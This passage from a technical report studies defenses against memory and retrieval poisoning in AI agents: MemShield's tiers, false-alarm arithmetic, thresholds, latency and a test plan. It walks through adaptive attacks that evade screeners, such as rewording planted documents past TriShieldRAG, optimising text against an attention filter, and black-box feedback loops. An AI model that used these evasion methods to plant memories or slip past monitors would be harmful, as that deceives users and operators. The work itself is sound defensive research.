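The first tier computes three numbers for the batch without calling a language model: the share of pairs written close together in time, the overlap among writers (1 minus the number of different writers divided by the number of entries), and the largest share of entries from one context, such as a single session. In the researchers' example, a question about whether a vegan could eat a certain sandwich retrieves one honest entry and three planted ones, which one account wrote within four seconds in one session. Three of the six pairs are close in time, so the first number is 0.5. The writer overlap is also 0.5,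 because the four entries have two writers, and the context share is 0.75, because three of the four entries come from the same session. A formula combines these into a score of 0.91, which is above the threshold of 0.78, so MemShield flags the batch.

Batches that pass go to the second tier, where an LLM judge estimates for each entry the probability that it is malicious. MemShield flags the batch if the highest estimate exceeds a threshold set from N clean batches. This method, conformal calibration, guarantees that the judge will wrongly flag a new clean batch with a probability of at most

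α + 1/(N + 1)

if the new batch comes from the same kind of data as the calibration set. With α = 0.05 and N = 30, the bound is about 8.2%. The third tier accepts whatever is left.

The researchers tested four models as judges, with three search encoders and four datasets:

| Judge model | Poisoned batches flagged: judge alone | Metadata alone | MemShield | Clean batches flagged by MemShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
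| Llama 70B | 31% | 99% | 99% | 12.2% |
| Llama 8B | 64% | 99% | 99% | 10.6% |
| Qwen 7B | 56% | 99% | 99% | 9.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 99% | 99% | 6.4% |

Mistral caught nothing because it gave nearly every entry a probability close to 1, which pushed the threshold to its maximum. MemShield made 67.8% fewer judge calls than running the judge on every entry would require, but the judge caught almost none of these attacks that the metadata had missed.

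The workshop abstract reports results within the 8.2% bound, but the presentation slides give an overall false positive rate of 9.6%. This is probably because the bound covers only the judge. The metadata tier has its own threshold, set to flag about 5% of clean batches, so the two tiers together could flag up to about 13% of them. The rate was above 10% in 23 of the 48 test combinations, although each had only 30 clean batches.

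Deshmukh and Das also tested attackers who changed their metadata. MemShield still flagged 73% of poisoned batches when the attacker switched between accounts and 87% when the attacker spread the entries over time. When the attacker disguised writer, timing and context at once, it flagged 47%. Detection rose with the number of planted entries, from 73% of batches with two to 93% with three and 100% with four or more. Attacks that use a single entry are outside MemShield's scope.

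The datasets contain general-knowledge questions and program code, where honest entries can come from many writers at different times. But in a personal memory, a user who describes a holiday plan may produce five honest notes within a minute, all from one session and written by the same assistant. MemShield treats this pattern as an attack. An operator would have to record the original source of each note as its writer, and probably compare sessions instead of minutes.

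A patient attacker with one account leaves much less of a pattern. Suppose the assistant retrieves two honest notes from other people and the two Northfield notes, which came from one address a month apart in separate email threads. The timing number is 0 and the context number is 0.25, the lowest possible for four entries. This batch differs from a clean one only in its writer overlap, which is also 0.25, and two honest emails from the same supplier would produce the same value.

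## False alarms, rare attacks and the cost of checking every write

A screener runs on every candidate entry, and nearly all of them are harmless. Most published tests contain a much larger share of attacks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors that look for attacks in records of an agent's actions. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. A detector that does well on such a test can still produce more false alarms than an operator can handle when attacks are rare.

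### What share of alerts is real

Let π be the share of candidate entries that are poisoned. Combined with the screener's true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR), it gives the share of alerts that are real, known as precision:

Precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

PromptArmor had a true positive rate of 67.67% and a false positive rate of 1.00% in Dash and colleagues' test. The real attack rate is unknown, so suppose 100 of every million candidate entries are poisoned. PromptArmor would catch about 68 of them and raise 9,999 false alarms on the other 999,900 entries. About one alert in 149 would be real. At one minute per alert, a reviewer would need about 168 hours to find the 68 attacks, and the other 32 would have been stored.

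Catching more attacks would barely raise the share of alerts that are real. Even with a true positive rate of 100%, only one alert in 101 would be real. At the measured true positive rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.007%, nearly 150 times lower than measured, for half the alerts to be real.

The result depends heavily on the assumed attack rate:

| Poisoned entries per million | Caught | False alarms | Alerts that are real | False positive rate at which half would be real |
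|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6,767 | 9,900 | 1 in 2.5 | 0.68% |
| 1,000 | 677 | 9,990 | 1 in 16 | 0.068% |
| 100 | 68 | 9,999 | 1 in 149 | 0.0068% |
| 10 | 7 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,479 | 0.00068% |

The 1.00% false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because it probably represents three false alarms in 300 harmless texts. That result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%. Even zero false alarms in 300 texts would only rule out rates above roughly 1%. Showing that a rate is below 0.007% would take more than 40,000 harmless entries without a false alarm.

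Computer security researchers faced this problem long before language models. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small office network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them left by two break-ins. If a detector caught every break-in and wrongly flagged one harmless record in 100,000, 66% of its alarms would be real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% would only reduce that share to 58%, but keeping perfect detection and raising the false alarm rate to one in 1,000 would reduce it to 2%. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits what such a system can do. Based on studies of plant operators, he also suggested that people stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings are false.

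Detectors for language models show the same pattern. In *PIDS-Bench*, one classifier had an F1 score above 0.98 on the standard test, but its precision fell from 89.3% when one in 10 inputs was an injection to 7.0% when one in 1,000 was.

The false-alarm rate also depends on the kind of harmless text being screened. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of a harder set of harmless ones. With attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision was 11.7% against the ordinary set and 3.9% against the harder one. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* describes a more extreme case. The first version of the study measured false alarms only on poisoned sessions in which no data had leaked. A test on 4,360 ordinary sessions then showed that the detector flagged any agent that looked something up in memory and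 then sent an email, which is a large part of an office assistant's job.

### What four defenses cost when nobody attacks

Bhowmik measured the cost of defenses on harmless conversations alone. The test used the first 150 turns of five long conversations from the LoCoMo collection, with 255 questions about them, and Bhowmik ran each condition three times. Mem0 stored the memories, and one small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, extracted them, answered the questions and ran both LLM-based defenses. There were four defenses:

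- a search for eight patterns typical of injections
- a source check that blocks anything not from the user
- an LLM that reads each turn before storage and labels it benign or suspicious
- an LLM that reads each retrieved memory before an answer and keeps or drops it

| Defense | Harmless items stopped | Extra tokens | Change in accuracy, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 0 of 2,250 turns | 0% | +0.7 (includes zero) |
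| Source check | 0 of 2,250 turns | 0% | +0.8 (includes zero) |
| LLM before storage | 9 of 2,250 turns (0.4%) | 1.5% | +4.7 (+0.4 to +9.1) |
| LLM at retrieval | 169 of 7,650 memories (2.2%) | 3.0% | +0.6 (−2.6 to +3.8) |
| All four | 9 turns and 101 memories | 4.5% | +4.7 (+0.1 to +9.4) |

The screener blocked the same three turns in each of the three runs, for nine blocks in total. Its verdicts were stable, but the false positive rate is based on only three errors in 750 turns. At that rate of 0.4%, the screener would raise about 4,000 false alarms per million turns. The test turns were friendly chats with no email from strangers, so the rate would probably be higher for an office assistant.

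The filter at retrieval did worse. It judged a memory again each time the search fetched it, so it dropped the average rejected memory 2.4 times, and 14.9% of questions lost at least one memory. An outside annotator, with Bhowmik deciding four unclear cases, found that the memory's content justified only two of 50 sampled drops. Of the 48 unjustified drops, 26 removed a memory relevant to the question. In three of those 26 cases, the system had answered correctly without a defense but not with the filter.

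None of the defenses detectably reduced accuracy. Bhowmik computed the confidence intervals by randomly resampling the questions 10,000 times and recalculating the change in accuracy each time. For the filter at retrieval, the interval runs from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 3.8. Across the defenses, the intervals extend 2.4 to 4.6 points on either side of the estimate, so this test could easily miss a real loss of one or two points.

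The 4.7-point gain may not be a real benefit, even though its interval excludes zero. Two other significance tests failed to distinguish it from chance. The interval mainly reflects which questions the test included, and it doesn't capture how blocking a turn changes the memories Mem0 extracts from everything that follows. In one conversation, only 31% of the answers matched the undefended system's word for word after a turn was blocked. Differences between stores alone can shift accuracy a lot. The source check never blocked anything, because LoCoMo doesn't record where a turn came from, yet accuracy on one conversation rose by 9.1 points under it.

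An earlier version of the study reported that the filter at retrieval lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. Bhowmik later found that the filtered condition had run on a different model from the baseline, and that the model change accounted for 2.9 of those points. An operator who tests a screener should use the same answering model with and without it.

### How long the checks take

Measured check times range from microseconds to many seconds. The fastest checks only match patterns or look up a record. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes one that compares a memory's recorded source with the action it would authorize. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a classifier in commercial use that outputs a single token, allow or block. Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, ask a model how well the source text supports a candidate fact, either five times or in a single pass.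 *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) writes a reason with each verdict, and *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) runs up to three LLM checks in a row on one desktop-class computer.

| Check | Time per item |
|---|---|
| Pattern rules in Aegis | Tens of microseconds |
| Source lookup in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* | 0.15 ms |
| *Persona Guardrail* | 19–25 ms (median) |
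| Zhang and Li, one pass | 23–28 ms |
| Trained classifiers in *Utility Under Attack* | About 200 ms |
| Zhang and Li, five samples | 264–363 ms |
| *SAFETY SENTRY* | 1.57 s |
| A-MAC, with one LLM call | 2.64 s |
| Three LLM checks in a row | 10–15 s |

The timings come from different hardware and tasks, so only large differences between them are meaningful. A complete memory write in *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) takes a median of 11 milliseconds, and one agent step in the *SAFETY SENTRY* test takes 3.75 seconds. Adding a 25-millisecond classifier would more than triple the write time, but a user waiting for the agent wouldn't notice the delay. A check that delayed the reply by several seconds would be obvious.

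The assistant can usually answer before the check runs, provided the system keeps the new entry out of retrieval until it passes. The user loses little, because the text stays in the context window for the rest of the conversation. The main inconvenience is that a second conversation started immediately won't have the new fact yet.

If the system stores an entry before checking it, another session can retrieve the unchecked entry, an agent that shares the memory can act on it, and the memory software can merge it with older notes. Deleting the entry later doesn't recall an email the assistant has already sent or undo the merge, so the system needs a record of everything that used the entry before it was checked.

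Checking entries in one nightly batch lets the judge compare a whole day's entries, which helps against repetition and split attacks, but each entry then waits 12 hours on average. That delay is acceptable for a document collection. It is too slow for details about a user, because someone who gives a new delivery address in the morning expects the assistant to use it that afternoon.

Some platforms already separate these stages. Amazon's AgentCore Memory, for example, extracts long-term memories in a process separate from the conversation. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs* recommends checking each event before the system saves it and again before consolidation. These arrangements don't protect the current conversation, because the assistant has already read the hostile text and may act on it immediately.

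### Setting the threshold by cost

Lowering a threshold catches more attacks and raises more false alarms. To choose between the two, an operator has to put a cost on each. Let M be the expected cost of storing a poisoned entry and F the cost of a false alarm. The average cost per candidate entry is

Cost = π × (1 − TPR) × M + (1 − π) × FPR × F

In a million writes that include 100 attacks, PromptArmor blocks 68 attacks and raises 9,999 false alarms. Ignoring running costs, it is worth using if M is at least 148 times F. M must account for the chance that a stored entry has no effect. Stored entries changed later behavior 17% of the time on OpenClaw and 65% on HERMES, so the harm from an attack that works would have to be about 850 times F on OpenClaw and about 230 times F on HERMES.

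An invented screener with three possible thresholds shows how the best threshold changes. The last three columns give the total cost per million entries, again assuming 100 attacks and a cost of 1 per false alarm.

| Threshold | Attacks caught | False positive rate | Cost if M = 50 | Cost if M = 200 | Cost if M = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40% | 0.05% | **3,500** | 12,500 | 60,500 |
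| Middle | 60% | 0.2% | 4,000 | **10,000** | 42,000 |
| Loose | 80% | 2% | 21,000 | 24,000 | **40,000** |

A single threshold would be wrong for most entries. A strict threshold, under which the screener flags an entry only on strong evidence, suits entries about tone or formatting, where a planted note does little damage. A loose threshold, under which weaker evidence is enough, suits entries about payment details and login rules.

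A classifier's score overstates the probability that an entry is poisoned when attacks are rarer among real entries than in the training data. Suppose a well-calibrated classifier learned from equal numbers of attacks and harmless texts, and gives an entry a score of 0.99. That score is 99 times as common among attacks as among harmless texts. If only one entry in 10,000 is poisoned, the odds that this one is poisoned are 1 to 9,999 before the classifier reads it and about 1 to 101 afterwards, which leaves about a 99% chance that it's harmless.

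The threshold must also be set on harmless entries like those the system will receive. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) set its detectors' thresholds on the same harmless texts it used to evaluate them, and notes that this overstates their performance because a deployed system must fix its threshold in advance. In *PIDS-Bench*, training one classifier five times with different random seeds gave best thresholds ranging from 0.01 to 0.904, so a value copied from another system may be useless.

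Some detectors have no good threshold. On harmless, security-related prompts from public collections, the same classifier still flagged 22.6% on average at the most favorable threshold that kept its F1 score at 0.95 or above. Rescaling its scores to make them better calibrated didn't change the false alarms at a threshold of 0.5, because the same texts still scored above it.

F should also include the loss of correct facts. At Zhang and Li's recommended threshold, their check admitted only 58% of the correct facts in one set of long conversations. The correct facts it rejected were mostly ones that the source implied but didn't state, and a third of what it stored was still wrong.

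### Cheap checks first

Running the fastest check first, as is usually advised, saves almost no work when attacks are this rare, because only blocked inputs skip the later checks. The proxy with three LLM checks stops a hostile input in about half a second if the first check catches it. Harmless inputs, which make up nearly all the traffic, must pass all three checks, and that takes 10 to 15 seconds. Fast rules save time by deciding which entries can skip the slow check.

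Aegis works this way, with an LLM judge that runs on only some writes. *Utility Under Attack* measured what each stage adds. The detector for passwords and other secrets caught 62% of injections hidden in tool data, because those attacks happened to contain strings that look like credentials. The rules written to detect injections caught none of the injections in tool data and 14.4% of direct injections. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the last stage, the pipeline caught 83.2% of injections in tool data and 74.1% of direct ones, while false alarms on the harmless NotInject sentences rose from 1.5% to 3.5%. The pipeline refused 109 of 124,462 ordinary conversation rounds (0.088%), all as suspected credential leaks. In some of those rounds, people were discussing how to configure their software.

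Sending only the riskier entries to the LLM also makes each alert more likely to be real. Suppose a rule picks out the 10% of entries that come from outsiders or affect money, credentials or recipients, and that all 100 attacks are among them. One in 1,000 entries in that group is then an attack, so PromptArmor would raise 999 false alarms instead of 9,999, and one alert in 16 would be real. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) similarly recommends limiting fraud checks to high-value decisions such as large transfers.

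This estimate is optimistic because the selected entries look more like attacks than the rest. If the false positive rate in that group were 3.3 times as high, as it was on Abbasi and colleagues' harder sessions, only one alert in 49 would be real. The routing rule can also make mistakes. If it treats 20 of the 100 attacks as trusted, those 20 never reach the LLM.

When two checks run on the same entry, flagging it if either check does catches more attacks but adds their false alarms together, which is how MemShield exceeded a false-alarm bound that covered only its judge. Flagging it only if both checks do reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. If a second, fully independent check also flagged 80% of the attacks PromptArmor caught and 1% of its false alarms, the two together would correctly flag 54 attacks and raise 100 false alarms, so about a third of the alerts would be real. Two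 language models reading the same sentence are unlikely to be that independent. A second check that uses different evidence, such as the software's log of who sent the text, is more likely to be.

### Refusing, holding and storing with limits

If only one alert in 149 is real, refusing every flagged entry discards 148 good ones for each attack it stops. AWS recommends blocking inputs that are clearly harmful and sending ambiguous ones to a queue for human review, along with the agent, session, time and source. Refusing an entry therefore makes sense when it contains something that almost never occurs in legitimate text, such as an English sentence spelled out in invisible tag characters.

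Quarantine keeps an entry out of use until there is a better basis for judging it than the screener's first guess. Qi and colleagues had their reviewers mark a memory for further review when it might be useful but its source, scope or independence was unclear. Of the 133 suspicious or borderline candidates they examined, 114 were finally labeled for rejection and 19 for review. In *TRACE* (2026), a held record can include a description of the evidence that would settle it, and the system judges the record again when that evidence arrives.

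If an assistant proposes 50 entries a day and its screen has a false positive rate of 1%, it will ask its user about a harmless entry every second day on average. If one entry in 10,000 is an attack, the user would see about 183 false alarms a year and about two real attacks, assuming the screen catches them all, and would probably learn to click "yes". Asking only about flagged entries that could do damage, and letting the others expire, would reduce the number of questions and help keep the review queue from filling up. Expired entries should be discarded rather than stored, because otherwise an attacker would only have to wait for a malicious entry to enter memory.

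Storing an entry with limits is gentler still. The system can save it as a claim from a named sender, restrict it to one client, or forbid actions based on it. Ranking untrusted entries lower in search results is another limit, but it can hide correct answers, as *Utility Under Attack* shows. After planted false facts had cut accuracy to 30%, Aegis's default penalty for untrusted sources raised it only to 31.7%, and a larger penalty raised it to 47.5%. But in a separate test with no attack, where the true answers had come from untrusted sources, the larger penalty cut accuracy from 85.8% to 4.2% because the search no longer returned any memory containing an answer. The paper proposes capping the number of retrieved entries from untrusted sources but hasn't tested this.

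### When the checker fails

Some checks will time out, hit a rate limit or return something the software can't read. The software can then store the entry anyway (failing open), refuse it (failing closed), or hold it and try again. Holding is nearly always the right choice for a memory because it doesn't have to be stored immediately. A filter on live replies often has to fail open or closed because someone is waiting for the reply.

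Timeouts are more common than one would expect from average speeds. In *Reflex-Guard* (2026), one version of a fast classifier has a median time of 41 milliseconds, but 1% of requests take longer than 326. A timeout of 300 milliseconds would therefore interrupt more than 10,000 checks per million entries. A system that fails open would store all of those entries unchecked, while one that fails closed would lose about as many harmless entries as it would to PromptArmor's false alarms. Very long inputs are a likely cause of delay, and an attacker controls their length. *Persona Guardrail* rejects the 2.1% of prompts that exceed its length limit before they reach the model. For a document, splitting the text and checking every part would be better than rejecting it.

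Failing open can also go unnoticed. When a verdict still failed after several retries, Bhowmik's earlier code recorded it as "benign" or "trust", so a broken defense looked like one that had found nothing. The current code stops the run instead. In another case, combining the four defenses disconnected the retrieval filter from the memory store, and the filter raised an error on every question. Bhowmik noticed this only because the program crashed.

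An operator can guard against this by comparing the number of verdicts with the number of writes, and by regularly submitting a harmless test entry that the screener should flag. AWS advises setting an alarm for a rise in the rejection rate. An alarm is also worth setting for a fall to zero, which can mean that the screener has nothing to check. Bhowmik's source check, for example, passed all 2,250 turns only because the data contained no sources.

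## Testing the screen against an attacker who knows it

A screener's true positive rate can collapse in a day, because an attacker who learns what it catches will send something else. Its false positive rate changes only when the habits of harmless users do, since most of them have never heard of the screener. A detection rate measured on a fixed set of attacks describes only those attacks, so the screener also has to be tested by an adaptive attacker, someone who knows how it works and shapes entries to pass it. AM-Sentry was never tested this way, but TrustRAG was. CamoDocs, an attack designed around TrustRAG's grouping step, succeeded more than three times as often on HotpotQA as PoisonedRAG had.

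*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) adapted attacks to 12 published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to make a model break its own rules). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. Four of the defenses were detectors that an operator might also use to screen memory entries. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against PromptGuard, Protect AI's detector and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. None of these tests involved stored memories. But many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office notes, and a detector could have flagged them only by also flagging many more harmless texts.

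### What an adaptive test has to state

Nasr and colleagues describe an adaptive attack as a loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores how close each one comes to the goal, keeps the best and uses them to write the next batch. A program or a person can run the loop. On a subset of the defenses they tested, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and more than 500 human participants collectively succeeded every time. The result depends on what the attacker knows, how long the loop runs, what feedback the attacker gets and what counts as success, so a report that leaves these out is hard to interpret.

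MELON, one of the 12 defenses, runs the assistant a second time with the user's request replaced, to check whether the fetched data alone triggers the same actions. The search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without any information about the defense and 95% with a full description. Security researchers normally assume that the attacker has the description, since prompts leak and many screeners are open source.

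An attacker can learn to evade a screen just from seeing whether each attempt gets through. Kumar and Sahaym attacked their own passage scorer with a program that received only this feedback and had 500 tries per passage. The share of planted passages that the scorer missed rose from 3.0% to 97.7%. With assistant memory, an attacker could get the same feedback by opening an account with the product and asking in a new conversation what the assistant remembers.

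Pulipaka and colleagues built their attack in a similar way, with one model proposing wordings and a second explaining why an assistant had not saved the planted memory. The attacker never saw the victim's memory, yet GPT-5.5 stored the planted entry in up to 99.8% of tests. Some defenses reduced the rate, but not reliably across models or against adapted wording.

Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. An operator can test with less computing, provided the report gives the number of tries and the computing time.

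An attack should count as successful only if it changes an answer or action, because an entry can pass the screener and still have no effect. Kumar and Sahaym therefore check that an edited passage still contains its false claim and that the search still retrieves it. In one test on a medical collection, the search retrieved only 18% of the planted passages, though all of those got past their scorer. Counting evasion alone would have put the success rate at 100% instead of 18%.

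### TriShieldRAG's three layers

Mohanty and colleagues designed TriShieldRAG so that an attacker who gets past one check still has to get past two more. Their July 2026 paper also describes how TriShieldRAG failed.

The first layer, Ingest Guard, gives each document a score before storage:

score = max(p, a, 0.7 × o + 0.3 × max(p, a))

Here p measures repetitive wording. The pattern score a adds 0.5 if the document contains the target question word for word, 0.4 if it is short and includes a question-like sentence, and 0.3 if it uses phrases of false authority such as "verified records". The outlier score o is the document's distance from the collection's average embedding. The guard blocks any document that scores 0.5 or more. In live use, the operator would need to supply a list of likely target questions.

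The second layer works at question time. It scores the five retrieved documents for trust and drops any below 0.35:

trust = 0.45 × source + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

In the third layer, Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2 each answer from the remaining documents, and the system accepts an answer that at least two of them give. If they all disagree, it removes the least trusted third of the documents, searches again and takes a second vote.

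Mohanty and colleagues tested TriShieldRAG with the passages released with PoisonedRAG, five for each of 100 questions. The adapted version of the attack leaves out the copied question and gives the document an ordinary title, but keeps the same false claims. It doesn't require access to the search encoder. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the system gave the attacker's answer.

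| Defense | Natural Questions: original | Natural Questions: adapted | HotpotQA: original | HotpotQA: adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 56% | 89% | 86% |
| Perplexity and duplicate filters | 77% | 56% | 85% | 85% |
| TriShieldRAG | 1% | 62% | 10% | 85% |

Ingest Guard provided nearly all of the protection against the original attack. Every planted document scored exactly 0.500, entirely because of the copied question, and the guard blocked it only because the rule was "0.5 or more" instead of "more than 0.5". Without the question, the scores fell to between 0.10 and 0.31, and all 500 documents passed. The same happened on the other two collections. The outlier score had no effect because the released program never computes the average embedding that the score requires.

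On Natural Questions, the change lowered the attack's success against the undefended system from 79% to 56%, although the researchers write that it has no downside for the attacker. The drop presumably occurred because the search fetched fewer of the documents. But the change also raised success against TriShieldRAG from 1% to 62%, so an attacker who expected the defense would still make it. The attack succeeded six points more often against TriShieldRAG than against no defense, but this difference did not recur on HotpotQA, so it is safer to conclude that TriShieldRAG gave no protection than that it does harm.

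### Why the later layers failed too

The consistency score measures how many of a document's words also appear in the other retrieved documents. Planted documents usually share more words with one another than honest ones do. Suppose a planted document scores 0.9 for consistency and 0.8 for relevance, while an honest document from an unknown source scores 0.4 and 0.6. Even with a source score of 0.1, the planted document gets a trust score of 0.52. The honest document gets 0.485 with the standard source score of 0.5.

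These scores are invented, except for the source scores, which match the experiment. Mohanty and colleagues had labeled the planted documents as poisoned, which led the software to lower its trust in them. The second layer failed even with these labels, which a real attacker would not supply.

They had expected the consistency score to start favoring planted documents once these made up half of those retrieved. They measured the actual share for each collection:

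| Collection | Planted share at which the score favors planted documents |
|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 21.4% |
| HotpotQA | 25.1% |
| MS-MARCO | 55.8% |

When five documents are retrieved, an attacker needs to have planted two of them on the first two collections and three on MS-MARCO. The researchers think MS-MARCO's threshold is higher because its web snippets share so much standard wording that legitimate documents also look consistent. Before measuring the threshold on MS-MARCO, they used document similarity to predict that it would be below 21.4%. The prediction was badly wrong, so an operator would have to measure the threshold on each collection.

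To test the last two layers alone, they skipped the search and set the number of planted documents among the five directly. These are the results for Natural Questions:

| Planted documents | Attacker's answer | Agreement among the models | Questions where the retry discarded an honest document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 | 11 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 | 6 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 | 0 |
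| 4 | 81% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 | 0 |

Agreement among the models was 0.94 when they were nearly always right and 0.96 when they were nearly always wrong. The models came from three companies and had different training data, but they all read the same documents, and five planted documents repeating one claim gave them little reason to disagree. On several questions, Claude gave the right answer or pointed out that the evidence was contradictory, but the two smaller models outvoted it. RobustRAG reads each document separately, which would at least limit each planted document to one vote.

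The retry doesn't clearly explain the extra six points on Natural Questions. Mohanty and colleagues say it discards the honest documents because the second layer rates them least trustworthy. But in the table, it never did this with three or more planted documents. It did this most often when there was no attack, because the models had phrased the same fact differently.

The case for layers depends on their errors being independent. Three layers that each miss 20% of attacks let only 0.8% through if their misses are independent, but 20% if they all miss the same attacks. TriShieldRAG's last two layers both work from the retrieved documents as a group, so an attacker whose documents dominate that group defeats both. Mohanty and colleagues suggest limiting how many retrieved documents can come from one source, which would reduce the attacker's share before either layer runs, but they haven't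 tested this.

### The AV Filter: evasion at a higher price

Some signals are harder to remove because the attack depends on them. In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) describe a filter based on attention, the weight a language model gives each earlier token when it produces the next one. They reason that if one passage among ten changes the answer, the model probably gives that passage unusually high weight while writing the answer.

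The Attention-Variance Filter (AV Filter) runs when a question is asked. It adds up the attention that the answer's tokens give to each passage, converts the sums to percentages, and computes the variance of those percentages. If the variance is above 26.2, the filter removes the passage with the largest share and repeats the calculation. It stops when the variance is no longer above 26.2 or when it has removed as many passages as the operator assumes an attacker could plant.

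If ten passages get equal attention, each gets 10% and the variance is zero. If one passage gets 28% and the rest get 8% each, the variance is (18² + 9 × 2²) / 10 = 36, and the filter removes that passage. If its share is only 25%, with the rest spread evenly, the variance is 25 and the passage stays.

An attacker can lower the planted passage's share by removing the words that point to the false answer, but those words also lead the model to give that answer. Choudhary and colleagues therefore used two search programs, GCG and AutoDAN, to search for wording that kept the false answer and lowered the variance. The table gives attack success rates with one planted passage among ten. The adapted column shows the better of the two programs' results.

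| Model | Question set | Original attack, no filter | Original attack, AV Filter | Adapted attack, AV Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 27.6% | 12.6% | 35% |
| Llama 2 | RealtimeQA, short answers | 17.2% | 6.6% | 30% |
| Llama 2 | Natural Questions | 5.8% | 3.6% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 30.0% | 8.4% | 25% |
| Mistral 7B | RealtimeQA, short answers | 23.4% | 8.6% | 25% |
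| Mistral 7B | Natural Questions | 9.2% | 4.0% | 35% |

The adapted attacks succeeded 22% of the time on average across both programs. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that the filter still helps, because the undefended system does worse under some attacks. The comparison is weak because the adapted attacks used only 20 questions per set, chosen mainly from those where the original attack had worked without a defense. A rate of 35% means seven successes in 20, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 57%.

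The attack took an average of 1.7 to 5.2 hours per question, depending on the setting. In the slowest setting, 20 questions took 4.3 days on one H100 graphics processor. The attacker also needed access to the model, the exact question and the nine honest passages. Choudhary and colleagues consider this impractical on a large scale, which seems right for an attacker who wants to corrupt thousands of answers. But at an assumed $3 an hour for the processor, one question costs at most about $16, which is little if the answer decides where a company sends a payment. Having to know the other passages is probably the greater obstacle, especially when the planted text goes into a private memory.

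The filter relies on most of the retrieved passages being benign and at least two containing the right answer. If only one does, that passage may attract most of the attention and the filter may remove it. The filter also needs an answer to analyze, so it can support a check before storage but can't replace one.

### A test plan

An operator can combine these lessons into one test, in this order:

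1. Freeze the screener, including its prompt and threshold. Set the threshold on harmless entries that the rest of the test won't use.
2. Run held-out attacks. These should differ from the development attacks in method, author and subject, because new sentences from an old template will share its giveaways.
3. Run harmless entries from the same source as the attacks. If the attacks arrive by email, the harmless set should be real email that went through the same text extraction, with plenty of changed addresses, standing instructions and new contacts.
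4. Give the attackers the design, a fixed number of tries and whatever feedback a real attacker could get. Let them develop the attack on one set of goals and measure it on another. Both a search program and people should try.
5. Follow every attack to a later session and record whether the system stored the entry, retrieved it and acted on it.

For the second step, Kumar and Sahaym recommend comparing the screener with trivial tests, such as counting words or looking for a copy of the question. On their medical collection, length alone separated planted from honest passages perfectly, so a good score there would be weak evidence that the screener works. They also recommend removing at least two giveaways, one at a time, because different giveaways mattered in different collections.

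Tests should also vary the number of planted entries. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested a detector that looks for unusual gaps between the search scores of retrieved passages, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of clean searches. On HotpotQA, it caught 59 of 60 successful attacks that planted one passage, but none of the 96 that planted five.

For the last step, Dahal and Xiong test each question four times, with and without planted passages and with and without the defense. This reveals errors that the defense itself causes. With one planted passage per question, the share of HotpotQA answers that endorsed the attacker's claim rose from 35% to 61% when they added only a prompt telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence.

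The scoring method can change whether a defense appears to work. With the same planted passages, a version of TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 of 100 responses but introduced it into 20 others, so a search for the answer's text showed no benefit. Dahal and Xiong read all 40. Sixteen of the removals were real, but only six of the new cases endorsed the false answer, while the other 14 questioned or rejected it. An LLM judge counted 35 endorsements without the defense and 11 with it, but it agreed with human reviewers on only 64 of 95 outputs, mainly because it was often uncertain. A person should therefore read a sample, including every case where the defense changed the result.

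The test should also count correct answers, because an attack can lower accuracy even when the model doesn't repeat the planted claim. In *Utility Under Attack*, only part of the lost accuracy came from the model adopting the false answers.

Recording each layer's decisions is worth the extra storage. Mohanty and colleagues logged what every layer did with every document, and without that log they would not have discovered that a single rule accounted for TriShieldRAG's good result.

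### How many attempts are enough

Results from small tests can vary widely between runs. When Mohanty and colleagues ran a pilot with ten questions, the three configurations had success rates of 50%, 50% and 60%. A second run on identical inputs gave 40%, 40% and 70%.

A result of zero is the easiest to misread. If n independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

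(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 100 attempts, p is about 3%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of attempts.

| Attempts, none successful | Success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The Wilson interval, which Dahal and Xiong use, gives a slightly higher limit of 3.7% for 100 attempts. Even a 3% success rate is high if the attacker can keep trying, since 100 independent emails would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

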